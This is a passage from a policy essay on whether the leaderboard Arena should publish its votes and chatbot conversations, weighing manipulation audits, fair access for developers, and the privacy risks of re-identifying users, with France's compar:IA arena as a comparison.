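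Arena's filters prevent some manipulation, but they remove enough votes that they could also distort the ranking. The limit on repeated prompts alone removes around 10% of votes. In Huang, Nasr and colleagues' simulation, less than 0.2% of the total votes were enough to move a model from fifth place to first. If even a small part of that 10% were removed unevenly across models, the filter could change the ranking as much as an attack.

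If Arena releases only the votes left after filtering, outsiders can recompute the rankings but can't check whether the votes were filtered correctly. They can't tell whether the excluded voters were cheating or had unusual tastes. For example, a statistical test might flag a person who writes only in Hungarian and keeps preferring the one model that is good at it. Outsiders also can't estimate how much cheating there was, because Arena has removed the clearest examples.

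Arena could also publish the excluded votes, each labelled with the filter that caught it. Anyone could then recalculate the ranking with and without each filter. But cheats could look up their own votes and learn which ones the filters missed. This is a better reason for secrecy than the risk that published answers will reveal a model's identity, but it applies mainly to recent votes and to the filter labels.

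### Delay, voter identifiers and auditors

Publishing votes a few months late would remove much of that risk. An attacker would learn what had worked only after Arena had had time to change its filters, and the voting history would describe an outdated leaderboard. Nobody has measured how quickly old votes lose their value to an attacker. The delay would also mean that outsiders discovered fraud too late to affect a product launch or a bet, although the possibility of later exposure might deter a provider that cares about its reputation.

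Even without voter identifiers, dated votes can reveal a clumsy attack. Suppose a model has 5,000 battles with a winner each month and normally wins 55% of them. If someone adds 3,127 wins in one month, its win rate jumps to 72%. An outsider would not know whether the cause was fraud or a change to the model, but would know which month's votes to examine.

Identifiers help to find the people responsible, as long as each votes often. In ten evenly matched battles, an ordinary voter would back the same model every time only about once in a thousand cases, so someone who does this stands out. If a thousand people cast three votes each, however, none of them stands out, because an ordinary voter would back the same model all three times in one case in eight. A scrambled identifier that changed with every release and was attached only to votes published without text would allow the simpler checks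 with less risk to privacy than one attached to conversations.

The remaining checks need the raw logs, including network addresses and everything the filters removed. In its FAQ, Arena already invites researchers to ask for "deeper access", and it could give auditors these logs under an agreement. The auditors could add known fake votes to a copy of the log, run Arena's filters on it and count how many fake votes the filters caught. This would test the defences without changing the live ranking, which *Leaderboard Hacking* also avoided doing, for ethical reasons. Arena could publish the share of fake votes caught and the share of honest votes wrongly removed without explaining how the filters work. For the result to persuade Arena's critics, someone other than Arena would have to choose the auditors, and more than one team would need access to the same logs.

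## Can conversations be published without exposing users?

The logs an auditor needs are sensitive because people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Most arena prompts reveal nothing personal, but a few contain enough to identify the writer, and current filters miss some of those. Once others have downloaded the data, the publisher cannot take it back. Publishing votes without the text carries almost none of this risk.

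### What people type

The best-known measurements of personal data in published chatbot conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its users got free access to the models in return for agreeing to publication, much as Arena's users do. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a commercial detector found some kind of personal data in more than 70% of sampled queries, although WildChat's makers had already tried to remove it. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive subject that these detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

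The 70% figure overstates the exposure. Most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and some of those names belonged to fictional characters, since many WildChat users were writing fiction. But the sample also contained a recommendation letter with a student's marks, access tokens for online services and a real passport number. Personal data appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, probably because people paste in whole documents without thinking about everything in them. The person exposed is often someone other than the user, such as the student in the letter, who never agreed to share their data.

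Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories that volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated. An AI model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, and 12% the writer's mood or personality. People rarely stated their age or gender outright. About 8,000 messages contained account credentials.

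Neither study measured Arena's current users, who may disclose less. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the French government's arena, points out that people testing models in an arena may write shorter and simpler prompts than people with a real task. Still, some of Arena's older data contains personal disclosures. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) searched 40,000 messages from WildChat and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* and kept 166 in which people disclosed something about themselves. In some of these, an NVIDIA detector found no names, email addresses, companies or locations to remove.

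### Why deleting names is not enough

WildChat's makers had cleaned their data with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds personal data by fixed rules. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of such tools, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items. GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, so language models do much better than fixed rules but still miss about a quarter of the items. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the best program missed a similar share, 21.3%, of personal items in text with unfamiliar styles, and that 54% of locations went undetected.

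What a publisher does with a detection matters as much as the detector. It can mask the item and publish the rest, or drop the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation contains three personal items and the program misses each with a probability of 21.3%. Masking leaves something behind unless the program finds all three, while dropping the conversation fails only if the program misses all three:

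> masking leaves at least one item: 1 − 0.787³ ≈ 51%
>
> the whole conversation slips through: 0.213³ ≈ 1%

The real advantage is smaller, because writing that hides one item will often hide the others too, and it disappears when a conversation contains only one item. Dropping conversations also removes some kinds of prompt more than others. If nearly half of translation requests contain a name, a strict filter will remove far more translation than trivia, and a ranking computed from the remaining votes may differ from the official one. The publisher can avoid that by deleting the text and keeping the vote.

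Even if software removed every name from a conversation, other details could still identify the user. Someone who mentions an unusual job, a town and a project may be the only person who fits, and an AI agent with a search engine can now look for that person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the author. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%), the wrong person in 25, and no one in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

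Those users had written a lot and had not tried to hide, so they were easy to identify. A set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 is closer to chat data. Professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and believe they succeeded with nine. They report that *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had already identified six of 24. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) linked interviews to people through descriptions of their work and unusual turns of phrase.

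*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm such matches, so Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had posted publicly about themselves on Reddit. The five strongest AI systems each named the right person in 47% to 48% of these. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that the systems had identified, at least one system still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Two of the five strongest systems used open-weight models, so an attacker does not depend on a company whose chatbot might refuse to help.

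The rates for ordinary battles would be far lower, because an interview about someone's career runs to hundreds of words, while a battle may contain a single impersonal question. But even a very low rate matters at Arena's scale. If one conversation in 10,000 identified its writer, the 140k set would contain about 14 such conversations, and Arena's full 700 million would contain 70,000.

Linking a user's conversations makes the problem worse. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a volunteer stated a personal characteristic, then asked an AI model to guess the volunteer's country, gender and age from the rest. It did well on country (0.86, where 1 is perfect) and gender (0.76), but poorly on age (0.51). For country and gender, the first 5% of a typical user's messages was enough, or about 50 messages for someone with a thousand. A single battle provides much less evidence, as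 long as the publisher leaves out any identifier that links it to the same person's other battles. LMSYS included a user ID in its 2023 release. The 140k set instead has a session ID, which links the battles within one continuous conversation, sometimes more than 100, but apparently not a person's separate visits.

Wrong guesses can hurt people too. The model misclassified half of the women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it did not correctly identify the age group of anyone over 45. Someone who used it to name the author of an embarrassing conversation could easily accuse the wrong person.

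### Why a release is permanent

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that when Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's makers what they had found, the makers took steps to remove it. This protects users only against later downloads, because it doesn't change copies that others had already made.

Under the licence for *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, users may not try to identify anyone or pass the data on, and must delete their copies if LMSYS asks. These conditions are sensible, but LMSYS can enforce them only against people it can find. At least one unofficial mirror already carries LMSYS's description of the dataset and the licence text.

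Arena kept even less control over the 140k set. Its open licence lets anyone republish the data, and Arena cannot revoke that permission. Stanford AIMS Lab already hosts a version with 128,287 comparisons. If Arena found a medical letter in the set, it could correct its own copy and ask other hosts to do the same.

A release also has to protect users from tools that do not exist yet. In July 2023, LMSYS said it had "attempted to remove" every conversation containing personal data from its first set, but it could not have tested the result against the search agents of 2026. A user's circumstances may also change, so that a question about visas or a religious doubt becomes dangerous years after publication.

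### What Arena's users agree to

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users acknowledge that they have "no expectation of privacy" in what they send. They keep ownership of what they write but give the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use it, pass it on and earn money from it. They also promise not to enter personal information, including medical and financial details, or to include any identifiable person without permission.

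That last promise puts the blame for disclosures on users without preventing them. Someone who pastes in a doctor's letter to have it explained has broken the terms, but is just as exposed if the letter appears in a dataset. The research on WildChat suggests that many people share private material like this after agreeing to publication.

Arena's FAQ and privacy policy give users different expectations of privacy. In the FAQ, which is much easier to read, Arena says it de-identifies whatever it shares. Under the privacy policy, however, Arena may publish data "including personal information" and is not responsible for what others do with it. Users can't tell whether Arena does publish personal information.

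Arena has also relaxed its stated policy on consent. In mid-2025, LMArena promised to publish prompts and answers only if users had consented to their inclusion in a public dataset. Arena's current evaluation policy has no such condition, although everyone who uses the site still accepts the terms. For people in Europe, the privacy policy gives Arena's "legitimate interests" as the main legal basis for research, with consent used only where the law requires it. Arena states that users direct it to disclose their information to AI developers by using those developers' models, though few visitors would describe what they were doing that way.

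Users can ask Arena to delete their information, but this may be difficult for those without an account because Arena says it may be unable to verify who they are. European users' right to deletion covers the information Arena holds, so it would not apply to copies of the 140k set that other people have downloaded.

Arena has changed how it cleans conversations several times. LMSYS dropped whole conversations from its first release in 2023 and masked personal details in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, while offering the raw text to researchers who applied. In 2025 LMArena named Microsoft's Azure detector as an example of the tools it used on data for providers. Mireshghallah and colleagues had used the same detector on WildChat and had to discard several of its categories, such as national identity numbers, because it made too many mistakes in them. By April 2026, Arena was naming a Google service instead,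 and the current policy mentions only "tools". None of these documents gives the share of conversations the tools remove or the share of personal data they miss.

### Can privacy justify giving companies more?

Arena promises in its policy to remove personal and sensitive data "before sharing any data", whether it is publishing conversations or giving them to providers. The main exception is the live prompt sent to a provider's server, for which Arena's policies describe no filter. Under the terms of use, providers that answer prompts may not have to keep them confidential.

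Those prompts may then become training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers, and Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that all six feed users' inputs back into their models. The study covers the companies' own chatbots, and different terms may apply to prompts sent through Arena. A model trained on private text can sometimes reproduce it, so text shared only with companies may still reach other people.

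There is still a fair argument for giving companies text that the public does not get. A company that signs a contract is identifiable, so Arena can limit how it uses the data, demand deletion and sue if it refuses. Arena can't do this with an anonymous person who downloads a file to find out what a former partner has been asking a chatbot. The same text can therefore be safe enough to share with a company that has promised not to look for names, but unsafe to publish.

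But this is an argument for choosing recipients by how they will treat the data. A university team that signs the same contract as a provider poses no greater risk to users, and probably has less use for their private information. Arena has not published the conditions it sets for providers, so outsiders cannot compare them with the ban on re-identification that LMSYS imposed on researchers. If the conditions are strict, Arena could offer academics and small developers access on the same terms. Privacy would be a weak reason to refuse them if Arena already shares the data with providers under loose conditions.

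Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about chat logs in general. Zaman and Garimella want publishers to control access, with binding agreements against re-identification and profiling, and to keep testing what an AI model can infer from the text. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that redaction alone is superficial, so it recommends controlling access and collecting less data. Accordingly, it publishes totals and code but keeps its commercial transcripts private.

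### compar:IA, an arena that publishes continuously

The French government has gone much further than Arena. Its arena, compar:IA, opened in October 2024 under the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital department, mainly to collect preferences in French. By 7 February 2026, according to Termignon and colleagues, people had submitted more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, 89% of them in French. The site offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary.

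Visitors to the site don't need an account. They tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data, write a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models, as on Arena. They can vote on the whole conversation or react to single messages. The site keeps only short-lived session identifiers, so a reader of the data can't follow one person from week to week. This also means researchers can't study how different groups vote, or correct for an audience that includes unusually many students.

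Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, compar:IA drops the entire conversation along with its votes and reactions, which removes about 5% of conversations. Termignon and colleagues considered masking individual details instead, but decided that the risk of incomplete masking and distorted meaning was still too high. Anyone who spots a mistake can report it through a public form, and the staff will remove the conversation by hand.

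The rest is published continuously as three datasets: conversations, votes and reactions. They carry the Etalab 2.0 licence, the standard open licence for French government data. Readers have to request access on Hugging Face, as 778 people had done, but can download the same data from the government's portal without asking. The unfiltered set is also on Hugging Face, but only for approved research.

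If compar:IA removes votes at the same rate as conversations, it has published about 237,000 of its 250,000 votes. That is more than 60% as many as the roughly 380,000 Arena has released in its own datasets, though compar:IA has a tiny fraction of Arena's traffic. The French site has also published a Bradley-Terry ranking since November 2025 and updates it every week, so regularly publishing its data has not stopped it from running a leaderboard.

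It is less clear how well the filter protects people, because Termignon and colleagues report the share of conversations it caught (5%) but not how many it missed. If it missed personal data as often as the best program in *Mind the Gap*, about 1,350 of every 100,000 conversations would be published with personal data in them. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent like Wen and Li's could identify people from the published text. Consent is also a worry, because Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through a national digital-skills course, and a ticked box is weak consent from a teenager doing coursework.

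Openness also changes what people write. Termignon and colleagues believe that users avoid confidential and work-related prompts because they know anything may be published, which leaves law, healthcare and office work thinly covered. This protects users' privacy but weakens a ranking that is supposed to reflect professional use. Arena's customers might also find the resulting data less valuable.

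The open licence also hasn't given developers equal training data. Answers from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, are available only for analysis and evaluation. A small developer may train on the prompts but not on the best models' answers. The votes lose much of their value without those answers, since each vote compares two particular answers. If Arena published everything, the same restrictions might apply, and Dominguez-Olmedo's plan to let every provider train on the full record would then need the leading providers' permission.

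compar:IA has much less at stake than Arena. It sells nothing, and Termignon and colleagues describe its ranking as exploratory and educational. Providers have little reason to train for it and cheats have little reason to attack it. Its record is good evidence that an arena can filter and publish most of its conversations as they come in. It reveals much less about how providers or manipulators would respond if Arena did the same.

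### Five release rules compared

The possible rules differ in what they offer auditors, smaller providers and researchers, and in how many users they expose. Here "full release" means publishing the unfiltered text, which none of the main parties to the dispute has asked for. Dominguez-Olmedo proposes applying the rule in the second row to everything Arena collects.

| Rule | Ranking audits | Equal training access | Research | Privacy |
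|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes without text | Enough to recompute the basic ranking | Almost none | Voting patterns only | Very low risk without lasting voter identifiers |
| Filtered text with votes | Good, if votes on removed conversations stay in | High, apart from live prompts and limits on using answers | Most questions | A few people exposed, permanently |
| Filtered text after a delay | Good for past rankings | Partial, because prompts age | Most questions, later | Slightly safer than immediate release |
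| Access on application | Very good, if critics can get in | Depends on whether small providers qualify | The most sensitive questions, but fewer people can repeat the work | Exposure limited to people bound by an agreement |
| Full release | Very good | Highest | Nearly everything | Many people exposed, permanently |

Delaying publication helps less with privacy than with vote manipulation, because an old conversation can identify its writer just as easily as a new one. A delay gives people time to ask for deletion and lets Arena run a better detector for personal information before it publishes the text, but attackers' tools also improve in that time.

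Arena could publish all the votes promptly, release filtered text some months later, and restrict the raw logs to approved applicants. The French platform compar:IA already publishes filtered data and restricts access to the rest. Arena's release would be better for audits than compar:IA's if it kept the vote from every conversation it removed.

Arena could also ask permission for each battle. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends consent-based systems in which people choose to share their conversations for research. A "keep this one private" button beside the vote would be simple to add. The published set would then lean towards subjects people don't mind sharing, as compar:IA's probably does already. But Arena would know how many battles were missing and which models they involved.

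Warning users before a prompt leaves their device would protect more people. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest running a small detector on the device, so that someone about to send a passport number can reconsider. Filters that Arena applies later protect only the copies it shares, whereas a user who heeds the warning also keeps the number from the two companies answering the prompt.

Because identification is cheap, Arena could also use it to protect users. At $1 to $4 per attempt, it could run an attack like that of Lermen and colleagues on every conversation in a set the size of the 140k release for between $136,000 and $543,000, and drop any that led to a real person. This would cost less if a cheaper model first found the prompts with no identifying clues, so that they could skip the test. Wen and Li propose something similar, using the record of a successful attack to locate the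 words that identified the person. A stronger agent may later identify people this one missed, so Arena would still have to decide how many users it was willing to expose.
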